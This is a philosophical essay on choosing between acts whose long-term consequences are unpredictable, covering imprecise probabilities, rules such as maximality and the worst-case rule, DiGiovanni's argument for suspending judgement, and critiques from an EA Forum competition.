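If you may always defer to a better-informed self who shares your tastes, you need not prefer the larger box. It still seems obvious that you should take it, because both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday and only the larger one also gives you $20. But suppose a version of you can see inside. If the coin landed heads, she compares skiing and $20 with the beach, and if it landed tails, she compares the beach and $20 with skiing. You know without looking that she has no preference in either case.

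Two attractive principles therefore conflict: judging an option by its chances of each outcome, and deferring to someone who knows more. The conflict arises only because you can't rank the holidays. If you thought them exactly equally good, your informed self would want the $20 either way. If you thought skiing much better, she would prefer whichever box held the ski voucher, so deferring to her wouldn't require you to have no preference. One way to avoid the conflict is to conclude that a rational person always has a ranking.

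Francis and Gustafsson think we should give up the principle of deference instead. Knowing that an informed person would have a certain attitude is not always a reason to adopt it. Suppose one bet pays slightly more if a coin lands heads and another pays slightly more if it lands tails. After the toss, your informed self will certainly prefer one bet to the other, but before the toss you should be indifferent. Or suppose (with invented figures) that you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and that either bet wins $10 or loses $20. Your informed self will certainly prefer one of the bets to not betting, but each bet loses $5 on average, so you should refuse both.

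They then explain why the larger box is better even though neither holiday is better than the other. Suppose the prizes are instead careers in law and poetry, and you care about income and fulfilment. The gambles offer the same chance of fulfilment, but one offers a higher income on average. You can add up each consideration separately without knowing how to trade one against the other.

Tarsney and colleagues build a different argument, which doesn't depend on deference. Two people are each going to be either artists or bankers, and these lives are incomparable. A fair coin decides what happens under each of two lotteries:

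| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first is an artist, the second a banker | The first is a banker, the second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, with slightly better lives | Both are bankers |

Lottery 2 gives each person the same chance of being a banker as Lottery 1 does, and a slightly better life if she becomes an artist. It is better for each person, so it seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, a world with one artist and one banker also seems incomparable to a world with two artists or two bankers. Then no possible result of Lottery 2 is better than any possible result of Lottery 1, which suggests that Lottery 2 can't be better.

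The puzzle disappears if we can rank the two lives. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, then two improved artists are better than one of each. If a banker's life is better, then two bankers are. Either way, Lottery 2 has a possible result that is better than every result of Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability. They think those who want to keep incomparability could most naturally reject the rule that a lottery can be better only if one of its results is. They also show that, when populations can be infinite or unlimited in size, this rule conflicts with the principle of doing what is better for everyone, even if all outcomes are comparable.

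Francis and Gustafsson give a more everyday counterexample to the rule. An employer offers you $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average. If you value money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, you should prefer the guaranteed offer, even if you can't say it is better than either of the packages in the toss.

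There are reasonable ways to keep incomparability, though each gives up something attractive. DiGiovanni objects to the whole approach because these arguments concern how preferences should fit together, not what A or B would lead to. Someone who accepts them would conclude that there must be a correct ranking of donating and not donating, but would still have no idea what it is.

The arguments may not apply to a donor who has no justified probabilities for the possible futures. In all of these puzzles, the agent knows that the coin is fair, and the difficulty is that some outcomes can't be compared. Without such probabilities, the donor could be unable to rank her acts even if she believed that every possible future has an exact value. Tarsney and colleagues prove, with a few extra assumptions, that if all outcomes are comparable, then so are a large class of lotteries over them. But a lottery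 in their sense has specified probabilities, which the donor can't justify.

### Nothing to lose

Some defenders grant that the critics may be right. Suppose an agent favoured A before she heard the criticism. A is still the better act if the critics are wrong, and if they are right, no act has better expected consequences than any other, so A is no worse than the alternatives. She can't be certain that they are right, so she may as well choose A. Like Pascal's wager, this argument recommends acting on a claim because of what is at stake if it is true, rather than because the evidence supports it.

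The wager works best for someone who already had a favourite, and its result also depends on why the critics might be wrong. If unknown effects cancel out, A is better by 3.6. But the critics might instead be wrong because her hunches about the far future are reliable, and then the comparison depends on what those hunches are. Suppose her hunch is that x − y is −100, which makes A worse by 6.4, and that she gives each of these possibilities a 10 percent chance and thinks the critics are right otherwise. Then the wager favours B, since 0.1 × 3.6 − 0.1 × 6.4 = −0.28. To use the wager at all, she needs to assign a probability to each way the critics might be wrong to deny that she has probabilities.

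DiGiovanni's main answer is that an agent may have something to lose even if the critics are right. He argues only that we can't compare acts by their total consequences for everyone, so a person can still have reasons to be honest, to keep her promises and to help someone in front of her. Suppose A is a campaign she can fund only by misleading her friends about where their money will go. If the critics are right, the deception counts against A and the campaign's total consequences don't count in its favour, so choosing A is a mistake.

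If the critics are wrong, the good that A does might outweigh the deception. She would then have to weigh a possible wrong to her friends against a benefit to the world that may be impossible to estimate, with no agreed unit for comparing the two. A defender of the wager can say that the benefit would be so large that even a small chance of it should outweigh the wrong. That reasoning would allow almost any dishonesty for the sake of a large enough future benefit, which many people will take as a reason to reject it.

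Supporters of the wager sometimes reply that unpredictable consequences undermine every other moral view as well. This is true of some views. A person who thinks she has a duty never to cause a death, however indirectly, has as much trouble as any consequentialist predicting whether her actions will lead to one in a thousand years. But a rule against lying to one's friends doesn't depend on a lie's distant consequences, and a person can tell whether she is following it.

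When no promise or other duty is involved, the wager is harmless, and an agent who accepts it may act exactly as a confident expected utility maximiser would. DiGiovanni thinks she should still be honest about her reasons. If she works on a cause because nobody has suggested anything better, she should be readier to change her mind when somebody does than if she had weighed the cause's consequences, in which case she would want strong evidence before leaving it.

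## Sets of probabilities and suspended judgement

An agent who can't say which of two acts has the better total consequences may still be sure that the chance of a good result isn't 1 percent or 99 percent, but have no reason to put it at 48 percent instead of 52. Many philosophers represent such beliefs by the set of all probability distributions that her evidence allows, instead of a single distribution, and call her probabilities imprecise.

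People who refuse to give a single probability do so mainly because they think any one number would be arbitrary. Hilary Greaves and Nate Soares have suggested that these people are only uncomfortable about committing to a number. In a June 2026 summary of his views, DiGiovanni replies that he objects because we have no reason to pick one precise value over many others, not because a number is difficult to produce.

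In the running example, A leads B by 3.6 + 0.1(x − y), where x and y are average values for what lies past the prediction horizon. Each distribution in the agent's set gives its own x and y. If x − y ranges from −50 to 80 across the set, A's lead ranges from −1.4 to 11.6.

As with Patricia's two careers, a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which is better. With a bonus of 1 for choosing A, the expected utility of A minus that of B ranges from −0.4 to 12.6, so B still has the higher expected utility under some of the agent's distributions.

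The limits of the range also have to be justified. If x − y couldn't fall below −30, A would lead by at least 0.6 under every distribution. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, concedes that exact limits are also arbitrary, and offers the set only as the least bad model of a vague state of mind. The vagueness doesn't matter if every reasonable lower limit is well below −36, where A's lead changes sign. If some reasonable limits are above −36 and others below it, it's unclear even whether she can compare the acts.

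### Choosing with a set

An agent with a set of distributions has many expected utilities for each act, so she needs a new rule for choosing. The table uses invented values, with x = 20 and y = 70 at one end of her range and x = 90 and y = 10 at the other.

| | Least favourable to A | Most favourable to A | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 11 | 18 | 11 |
| Act B | 12.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Under maximality, she prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Neither act meets this condition, so she may choose either.

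The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler are known for a more cautious rule. The agent finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities, then chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. Here she should choose A, because 11 is more than 6.4.

This worst-case rule always gives her a ranking, but the ranking can depend on things her choice doesn't affect. Suppose she learns of a danger that is equally great whichever act she chooses. It lowers the expected utility of both acts by 8 under the distribution least favourable to A and by 1 under the other. A is now worth 3 or 17, and B is worth 4.4 or 5.4, so she should switch to B, even though the difference between the acts under each distribution hasn't changed. In ordinary expected utility theory, a loss common to both acts would cancel. An agent who follows the worst-case rule has to value even the parts of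 history that her choice doesn't affect.

Another rule, E-admissibility, permits any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. If A and B are the only options, it permits both, as maximality does. The two rules can disagree when there are three or more acts, because an act may not be best under any distribution even though no single alternative is better than it under every distribution.

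Averaging over the set would produce a ranking, but DiGiovanni points out that it brings back the arbitrary precision the set was meant to avoid. If the agent gave equal weight to the two ends of her range, A would lead by 5.1. If she gave more than about 89 percent of the weight to the end that favours B, B would lead. Choosing the weights would amount to choosing a single distribution, which she couldn't justify.

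### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga rejects the whole approach in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), arguing that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities, because otherwise she could reasonably turn down a guaranteed profit.

Suppose that an agent's probability for rain tomorrow in a distant city runs from 20 to 80 percent. A bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $12 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. She knows that he will then offer a bet that wins $12 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The expected value of each bet runs from −$5.60 to $7.60, so under maximality she may refuse either one. But if she refuses both, she gives up the $2 she would have won by accepting both, whatever the weather.

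Someone with an exact probability can't end up in this position. She takes the bet on rain if she thinks rain is more than about 45 percent likely, and the bet on dry weather if she thinks rain is less than about 55 percent likely. Every probability satisfies at least one of these conditions.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rational choice, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way is to judge whole plans. Under every distribution, taking both bets is worth $2 more than refusing both, so an agent who applies maximality to plans won't refuse both. As with money pumps, she then has to remember what she has already turned down.

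An agent who follows the worst-case rule can avoid the loss by looking ahead. If she has taken the bet on rain, the bet on dry weather turns a possible expected loss of $5.60 into a certain gain of $2, so she will take it. If she has refused the bet on rain, she will refuse the other bet too and end up with nothing. She foresees this, so she takes both bets. Sahlin and Weirich also defend the worst-case rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*.

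These replies seem good enough for bets on the weather. For acts with unpredictable consequences, Elga's objection has the same limits as the money pump arguments. Nobody can settle bets on the year 3000, and the threat of a loss doesn't help an agent find the right probability.

### An ideal agent with missing probabilities

Computer scientists face the same choice of rules when they describe idealised agents. One such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI acts, observes the result, and receives a reward. It considers every environment that a program of a certain kind could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

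Some of these programs predict only the beginning of a history (the sequence of the agent's actions and observations) and then stop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI can't leave them out. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as the chance that the history ends, or in effect that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that treating it as ignorance is just as natural. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history, and each way of dividing it among them gives a different probability distribution.

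Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a future worth 10 and 0.3 to a future worth 4. The remaining 0.2 is unassigned, and every possible future is worth between 0 and 10. The assigned probabilities contribute 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. The unassigned 0.2 adds between 0 and 2, so the agent's expected utility is between 6.2 and 8.2.

To get a single value from this, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one. For each level of utility, it takes the probability that definitely belongs to futures at least that good, then adds up these probabilities across all levels. In the example, 0.8 definitely belongs to futures worth at least 4, and 0.5 to futures worth 10. The first 4 units of utility are therefore weighted by 0.8 and the next 6 by 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.2, the bottom of the range. A theorem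 of Gilboa and Schmeidler shows that the Choquet integral always equals the bottom of the range, so an agent that maximises it follows the worst-case rule.

If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation brings no further rewards, and neither does death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total reward then equals the value that AIXI researchers were already using. So an agent will behave the same way whether it treats the missing probability as the probability of death or as ignorance and expects the worst.

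They can behave differently if every reward is positive. In an example from the paper, the agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Each time it picks 2, there is an even chance that the predictions stop. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always picking 1 has a value of 1. Always picking 2 has a value of only 2/3 if the end of the predictions is interpreted as death. If it is interpreted as ignorance, the value rises to 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent should always pick 2.

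Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They mention the alternative of ignoring the programs that have stopped and scaling up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the first example, this gives 6.2/0.8 = 7.75. An agent offered a guaranteed 7 instead should take it under the worst-case rule and refuse it after rescaling, while maximality would permit either choice. The missing probability is much like a catch-all entry for outcomes nobody has thought of. Even an agent that could consider every one of these programs would need a way to value that entry, and its observations wouldn't determine which way is right.

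### The case for suspending judgement

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often rank causes by how much good a donation does. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argued that many of these rankings are hard to reconcile with maximality, because the indirect effects of our acts are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He concluded that we lack a compelling decision theory that takes the distant future seriously without downplaying how uncertain it is.

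DiGiovanni draws a more radical conclusion. The 2026 version of his argument concerns preferences based only on an impartial comparison of consequences for everyone, and it has three premises:

1. Normative: to justify preferring A to B on these grounds, an agent must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
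2. Conceptual: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. The acts are then incomparable.
3. Empirical: our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

It follows that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds.

The normative premise rules out choosing A merely because it fits a good rule of thumb. A donor might say she supports education because it usually helps. DiGiovanni would ask why she thinks this rule tracks total consequences, because if it doesn't, she has no impartial reason to follow it.

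The conceptual premise excludes both exact expected values and forced best guesses. Ryan Greenblatt has objected that maximising an exact expected value may still be the right standard for us, even though we fall short of ideal reasoning. This objection again relies on the distinction between a standard and a procedure. DiGiovanni replies that a standard has to fit the evidence we have. If that evidence doesn't fix a value for A, "choose the act with the higher value" isn't a standard that we are failing to meet. He also doubts that an ideal agent would always have exact values.

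A set of distributions stops an agent from comparing two acts only if the set is wide enough, so much depends on the empirical premise. To show how wide it might be, DiGiovanni starts from the outcomes we have thought of, such as "a superintelligence with the wrong goals takes over". This outcome covers many futures. The superintelligence might use everything within its reach to make paperclips, or it might leave humans one percent of it. One reasonable distribution gives the paperclip future 80 percent of the outcome's probability and the other future 20 percent, and another distribution reverses the figures. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10 (invented values), the outcome is worth 2 on the first distribution and 8 on the second. Every other outcome on the list also has a range of values, as does the catch-all.

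Splitting the outcomes more finely doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a campaigner wants people to take the welfare of digital minds seriously. She can distinguish cases by whether sentience is easy to detect and whether the public is sympathetic. Each distinction multiplies the cases, and in each one she still has to decide whether preventing cruelty to AI systems outweighs the risk of making them harder to control.

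DiGiovanni's fullest example is AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He guesses that working on it might change the probability that rogue AI permanently determines the future by anything from −0.02 to +0.01. The work could backfire, for example by making AI companies complacent. His range for the change in the probability that benevolent humans determine the future is −0.005 to +0.01. He says he made these numbers up. With ranges like these, the work is beneficial on some estimates and harmful on others.

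Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that reasonable ranges are so wide. DiGiovanni quotes their view that no reasonable set includes a distribution on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. He thinks they greatly underestimate how such work could backfire. Calculation can't settle this, because they disagree about the inputs. The made-up ranges show how DiGiovanni's conclusion could be true, but they aren't evidence that our ignorance is that severe.

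Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that nobody knows how well we must understand a decision to trust a best guess rather than suspend judgement. DiGiovanni's test, whether the choice depends on arbitrary details, clearly separates eating a sandwich from colonising space, but most acts of charity are somewhere in between.

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to impartial altruism and other values with equally broad scope. As in his answer to the wager, it does not affect reasons such as honesty and compassion.

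### The competition

In June 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, announced a competition for the best critiques of this argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, gave first prize to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning essays but said none had significantly changed their minds.

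This is weak evidence that the argument is sound. DiGiovanni was judging criticisms of his own work, he credits Clifton with some of its main points, and Mogensen had already argued for a related conclusion. The judges' detailed comments are more useful than their verdict.

### Thornley's coin

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts sets of probabilities and tries to show that they guide us more than DiGiovanni thinks. His argument applies only to choices between at least three acts.

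Suppose a donor can campaign for stronger international institutions, campaign against them, or give her money to a local library. On one of her distributions, such institutions mostly prevent wars. On another, they mostly help future tyrants. Her set contains these two and every mixture of them. The values are invented:

| | Institutions prevent wars | Institutions help tyrants |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for | 10 | 0 |
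| Campaign against | 0 | 10 |
| Library | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between the campaigns | 5 | 5 |

Under maximality, she may choose the library, because neither campaign beats it on both distributions. But the library is never the best choice, because on any mixture of the two distributions, at least one campaign is worth 5 or more. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between the campaigns, her expected value is 5 on every distribution, compared with 4 for the library.

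Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose the library even without a coin to toss, although the donor can't expect her idealised self to prefer either particular campaign. If he's right, the normative premise is false. He also argues that even someone who accepts all three premises has to admit that the coin toss beats the library, because it does so on every distribution in her set. So DiGiovanni's conclusion, that we're never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, doesn't follow.

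More generally, if there are finitely many acts and the set of distributions includes all mixtures of its members, any act that is never best loses to some lottery over the other acts. Conversely, no act or lottery beats an act that is uniquely best on at least one distribution. Thornley infers that we should avoid acts that are never best and choose one that is uniquely best somewhere. To find one, an agent can ask what probabilities she would give if forced to state them, and maximise expected utility with those. He says this takes us almost back to maximising expected utility with a single distribution.

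That overstates how much he has recovered. A traditional expected utility maximiser chooses an act because her probabilities make it best, and she uses the same probabilities next time. Someone following Thornley's rule may use one distribution today and another tomorrow. A commenter made this point, and Thornley agreed that "almost back" may have been too strong. In the running example, the rule still permits either act, because A is best at one end of the range and B is best at the other.

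It is also hard to tell which real acts are never best. Thornley's example was giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He argued that to think this the best act, you would have to think it better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and no amount of reflection could show that. A commenter replied that $5 might tie with those amounts, and that an act tied for best doesn't count as never best. Thornley conceded that his test fails. An agent must instead ask directly whether reflection could lead her to judge an act at least as good as every alternative, which he admitted is much harder.

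Clifton had a deeper worry about lotteries. Before the coin lands, the donor must prefer tossing it to funding the library. Once it lands, she must choose between the library and one campaign, and she can't compare the two. So she knows in advance that, however the coin lands, she will lose her preference for the plan before she carries it out. Thornley replies that he uses lotteries only to rule acts out and doesn't recommend choosing them. He adds that someone might reasonably prefer a coin toss for another reason, such as its being a fair way to decide which of two people gets a benefit.

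Fairness doesn't explain the donor's preference, though, because both campaigns are meant to benefit everyone. She wants to toss the coin because that makes the result independent of a question she can't answer. This seems a good reason before the toss, but it gives her no reason to go through with the campaign afterwards. She has to commit to the plan, as she did with Elga's bets.

In the published results, a judge also objected that being best on one distribution is very weak support for an act. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one distribution and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. The judge didn't think such support should outweigh other moral views. Thornley partly agrees, since he would let rules against lying or harming people exclude some acts before applying his own rule.

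### Vinding's degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, rejects maximality itself. He objects that a single distribution can block a preference that all the others support. Suppose an act might prevent a group of people from being tortured for life. Depending on the distribution, its expected effect ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under maximality, an agent is permitted to do nothing instead, because one end of the range is slightly below zero.

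A tiny piece of evidence can also take the agent from having no preference to being required to act, if it moves the bottom of the range just above zero. Much stronger evidence that moves only the top of the range makes no difference. Vinding finds it implausible that so much should depend on exactly where the ends of the range fall, since they are vague.

He proposes that preferences should come in degrees, and illustrates the idea with a formula. If A has a higher expected value than B on every distribution, A is fully preferred. Otherwise, the degree of preference for A is

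(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

Suppose A's expected value runs from 2 to 10 and B's from 1 to 5, and that neither has the higher expected value on every distribution. The midpoints are 6 and 3 and half the widths are 4 and 2, so the degree of preference for A is (6 − 3)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. In the running example, where A runs from 11 to 18 and B from 6.4 to 12.4, it is about 0.78. Wider ranges weaken the preference but do not remove it.

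Clifton and Mogensen had written about rules for imprecise probabilities before the competition, and the panel found Vinding's criticisms of maximality important. But one judge pointed out that consequences common to both acts can reverse the formula's verdict. Vinding himself gives an example with four distributions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
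| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Common background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Without the background, the agent prefers A to a degree of 0.5. With it, she prefers B to the same degree, even though the background is the same whichever act she chooses. Vinding suggests this may be acceptable because, before we know the outcome, the background can affect our expectations about each act's total differently. But the worst-case rule has the same fault, and it is a serious one for an agent who can't predict the future.

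His formula is also vulnerable to outliers, which were his main complaint about maximality. In the example with ranges of 2 to 10 and 1 to 5, adding a distribution on which A is worth −20 and B is worth 3 lowers A's midpoint to −5 and changes the degree of preference from 0.5 in favour of A to about 0.47 in favour of B. Under maximality, the extra distribution would change nothing, because the acts were already incomparable. Vinding offers the formula only as a simple illustration and suggests that a better one might consider how well the evidence supports each distribution. The agent would then need a way to measure that support.

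Another judge doubted that any such formula could guide us in practice. If the ends of our ranges are hopelessly vague, the midpoints are too, and we may be unable to say that A is better even to a small degree. Vinding answers that the doubtful region would be much narrower than under maximality, since it would include only acts whose midpoints are close. He thinks the evidence favours some strategies, such as research into these questions and building up money and talent for later use. The judge thought that such strategies could have large unintended effects of their own, so the two still disagree about how much we know about the distant effects of our actions.

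### What DiGiovanni clarified

DiGiovanni posted a list of misunderstandings to the EA Forum on 1 September 2026. He doesn't think an agent must know what her idealised self would conclude. If she has exactly as much reason to think her idealised self would assign an act a value of 10 as a value of −10, and the same holds for every other pair of opposite values, she should expect a value of zero.

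He also grants that we often have impartial reasons to act. A bed net may save a child, and that is a reason to buy it. He denies only that such reasons, on balance, favour buying it over the alternatives. So a critic who identifies one good effect of an act hasn't refuted him unless she can also say how to weigh it against the other effects.

DiGiovanni argues that we have positive grounds to expect weighty considerations on both sides, with no clear way to tell which side is weightier. Some of these considerations concern outcomes we have already thought of but can describe only roughly. He thinks we can't ignore such consequences for lack of information, because we do have information about them, though it is ambiguous. Several entrants took him to argue from the mere possibility of reasons that nobody has thought of, but he agrees that a person can't justify doing nothing by saying that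 some unknown objection might exist.

Finally, he says that everyday choices and choices about the whole future differ in degree. Our knowledge is incomplete in both cases, but he thinks the gaps are far larger in the second. This makes his position easier to reconcile with common sense, since he doesn't have to deny that we can choose a safe route home. It also makes the empirical premise easier to criticise. In the running example, a critic needs only to show that x − y can't reasonably be as low as −36, not that we can predict the distant future. DiGiovanni accepts that people don't literally carry sets of distributions in their heads and that he judges the width of these sets informally. A critic's judgement that the range is narrower would also be informal, and he would ask her to show that it isn't arbitrary.

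## Choosing without valuing what cannot be predicted

An agent who can't narrow her range for x − y might try to choose without it. Chess players do something similar on almost every move, since they can rarely follow a position to the end of the game.

### Stopping early and scoring the position

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess without searching every line to checkmate. It would look a few moves ahead and score each position it reached. Shannon's sample formula counted a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

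The program then works backwards. Suppose the opponent's possible replies to one move lead to scores of +2 or −1, and the replies to another lead to +1 or +0.5. A good opponent will choose −1 in the first case and +0.5 in the second, so the program should play the second move.

The score stands in for the rest of the game. An agent in an uncertain world can use scores in the same way, but she averages over the situations an act might lead to instead of assuming the worst. If each score equals the expected utility of continuing from that situation, she still maximises expected utility even though she looks no further ahead.

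Programmers can test their scores because chess games end. They can collect thousands of positions that the formula scores at +1 and count how many White went on to win. If White wins less often from positions scored at +2, the formula is wrong and they can adjust it. They also noticed that their programs lost some games because the search stopped too early. A program about to lose a rook may give away pawns to delay the loss until just beyond the last move it examines, and then count the rook as safe. Programmers now make the search continue until the captures run out.

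A score for the state of the world in fifty years is much harder to test. An agent might base one on income, life expectancy and the number of countries at peace. Suppose her formula scores the situation past the prediction horizon at 60 if she chooses A and 50 if she chooses B. In the running example, A then leads by 3.6 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. To rely on this lead, she needs reason to think that the formula hasn't overestimated the difference between x and y by more than 46.

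The agent could apply her formula to the world of 1926 and see how well it predicted the world of 1976. But she would have to use the formula to score 1976 as well, because history continued after that year. Some game-playing programs learn by adjusting each score towards the score a few moves later, which works because the last score in each chain comes from a finished game. Without a final result, the agent can learn only whether her formula predicts its own later scores.

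Even a measure that predicts well can mislead people who act on it. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. In a trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. The doctors could correct their mistake because the deaths came soon enough to count, but someone who chooses policies by their effect on average income in 2076 will not find out how that income affected people in the year 3000.

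Stopping early is therefore a good method for an agent whose concerns end within a period she has evidence about, such as someone planning for retirement. An agent who cares about everything that follows maximises expected utility this way only if she thinks her scores estimate the value of what follows. Otherwise, she is maximising expected score instead of expected utility. Leaving the scores out has the same effect as giving every situation the same score, so she would then need an argument that the unknown effects cancel.

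### Keeping options open

An agent could also put off the decision until she knows more. The Australian conservationist can go on paying people to uproot the cactus this year and release the moth next year, but once she has released it she can't call it back. Suppose that releasing the moth is worth 20 if nothing goes wrong and −80 if it attacks something valuable. A year of greenhouse tests would cost 2 and reveal any such problem, in which case she would keep the moth locked up. If p is the probability of a problem, the expected utilities are

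Release now: 20(1 − p) − 80p = 20 − 100p

Test first: 20(1 − p) − 2 = 18 − 20p

She should test first if p, the chance of a nasty surprise, is above 2.5 percent. She doesn't have to know which plant the moth might eat or settle on a value of p, as long as she is confident that p is above that threshold. If p is 10 percent, testing first is worth 16 and releasing the moth now is worth 10. This is ordinary expected utility maximisation, with waiting as one of the acts. The value of being able to change one's mind is called option value.

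Greaves and MacAskill apply the same idea to humanity as a whole. Our descendants will know about possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. Instead of guessing what those are, we could save money, do research and prevent catastrophes that would leave our descendants with no choices to make.

The conservationist knows how she will use the test results, but a donor who leaves money to the people of 2100 doesn't know what they will do with it. People with more wealth and knowledge than their ancestors have eradicated smallpox, but they have also built nuclear weapons and factory farms. Suppose the people of 2100 use the money to make the world better by 20 with probability q, and otherwise make it worse by 20. If saving the money means giving up a benefit of 1, it is worth doing only if q is above 52.5 percent. If the donor can justify only a range for q from 40 to 80 percent, the expected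 value of saving ranges from −5 to 11, so she can't say whether it is a good idea.

DiGiovanni extends this objection to the most cautious ways of keeping options open. A donor who saves her money may inspire others to save theirs, and together they may miss an opportunity that won't return. Someone who spends her evenings researching a plan may become attached to it and later carry it out, although it is worse than what she would otherwise have done. He expects readers to call this nitpicking, but replies that we can't weigh such side effects precisely enough to say the intended benefits are larger.

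It can also be unclear which acts keep options open. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, intended to prevent pandemics, might help someone build a weapon. A public warning about a catastrophe might give ideas to people who want to cause one.

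None of this counts against testing the moth, but an agent can't avoid judging the distant future by leaving that judgement to others, because she then has to judge what they will do. Option value is part of her expected utility calculation if she can justify a probability that they will use their options well; otherwise, "keep your options open" is a rule of thumb.

### Rules of thumb

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, simplify a decision by ignoring some of the available information. In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen defend the use of heuristics by people who are clueless about the long-term effects of ordinary decisions.

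Ignoring information can lead to better decisions, because a complicated method may mistake accidents in the data for lasting patterns. For example, in 2009 three economists compared fourteen sophisticated methods of choosing a portfolio with dividing one's money equally among the available assets. None of the fourteen did consistently better than equal division. The economists estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data before it could be expected to do better.

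But the economists could show that the simple rule worked because they knew what each portfolio had earned. DiGiovanni asks for a similar reason to think that any rule of thumb tracks the total consequences of our acts. A rule's past successes are evidence for it only if we know what counts as success. For example, encouraging philosophical reflection has probably been good for human welfare over the past two centuries, but DiGiovanni notes that the results of modern philosophy would look disastrous to someone in 1800 who aimed to save immortal souls. A person who wants to benefit everyone who will ever live is also concerned with welfare, but her stakes are more like those of the person trying to save souls, so it isn't obvious which track record she should consult.

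Another defence is that simple arguments have fewer steps that could be wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued on these grounds that the case for economic progress or better information holds up even if our picture of the future is badly mistaken. He is right that a long chain of reasoning is less likely to be correct than a short one, but an act may have many indirect effects. Suppose its direct effect is certain and worth 4, and it also has 1,000 possible indirect effects, each with a 1 percent chance of happening and each worth 5 or −5. Together, the indirect effects contribute anything from −50 to 50 to the act's expected utility, depending on how many are good. Each one is too unlikely to worry about by itself, but the agent can't ignore them all unless she has reason to think the good and bad ones roughly balance.

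Thorstad and Mogensen also object to representing cluelessness with sets of probabilities, partly because rules such as maximality then permit too many options. Kollin and colleagues reply that a model of someone's beliefs isn't wrong just because it leads to an inconvenient rule for choosing. This seems right, since an agent's wish for guidance isn't evidence about the consequences of her acts.

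A heuristic can serve as a procedure for maximising expected utility if there is reason to think that people who follow it choose acts with higher expected utility than they otherwise would. Investors have such a reason, and so does a chess player who follows the advice to castle early. Without such a reason, a rule needs some other justification, which the rule that one should keep promises has.

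### Bracketing

A donor can know that malaria nets are good for the children who sleep under them without having a theory of population growth. In *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, Clifton (2025) suggests that decision theorists should look more closely at the reasons behind our beliefs and preferences. DiGiovanni credits him with the following argument. The benefit to the children gives the donor a reason to buy nets. If she can't tell whether the other effects favour buying them, those effects give her no reason to do anything else, so her only reason is one for buying the nets.

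Kollin and colleagues turn this into a formal rule. They represent the agent's beliefs by a set of probability distributions and divide the world into beneficiaries, such as individual people. One act is better than another for a group of beneficiaries if its expected total value for the group is at least as high under every distribution and higher under at least one. If each act has the higher expected total under some distributions, the two are incomparable for that group. An agent who brackets bases her choice on the effects she can compare and sets the others aside.

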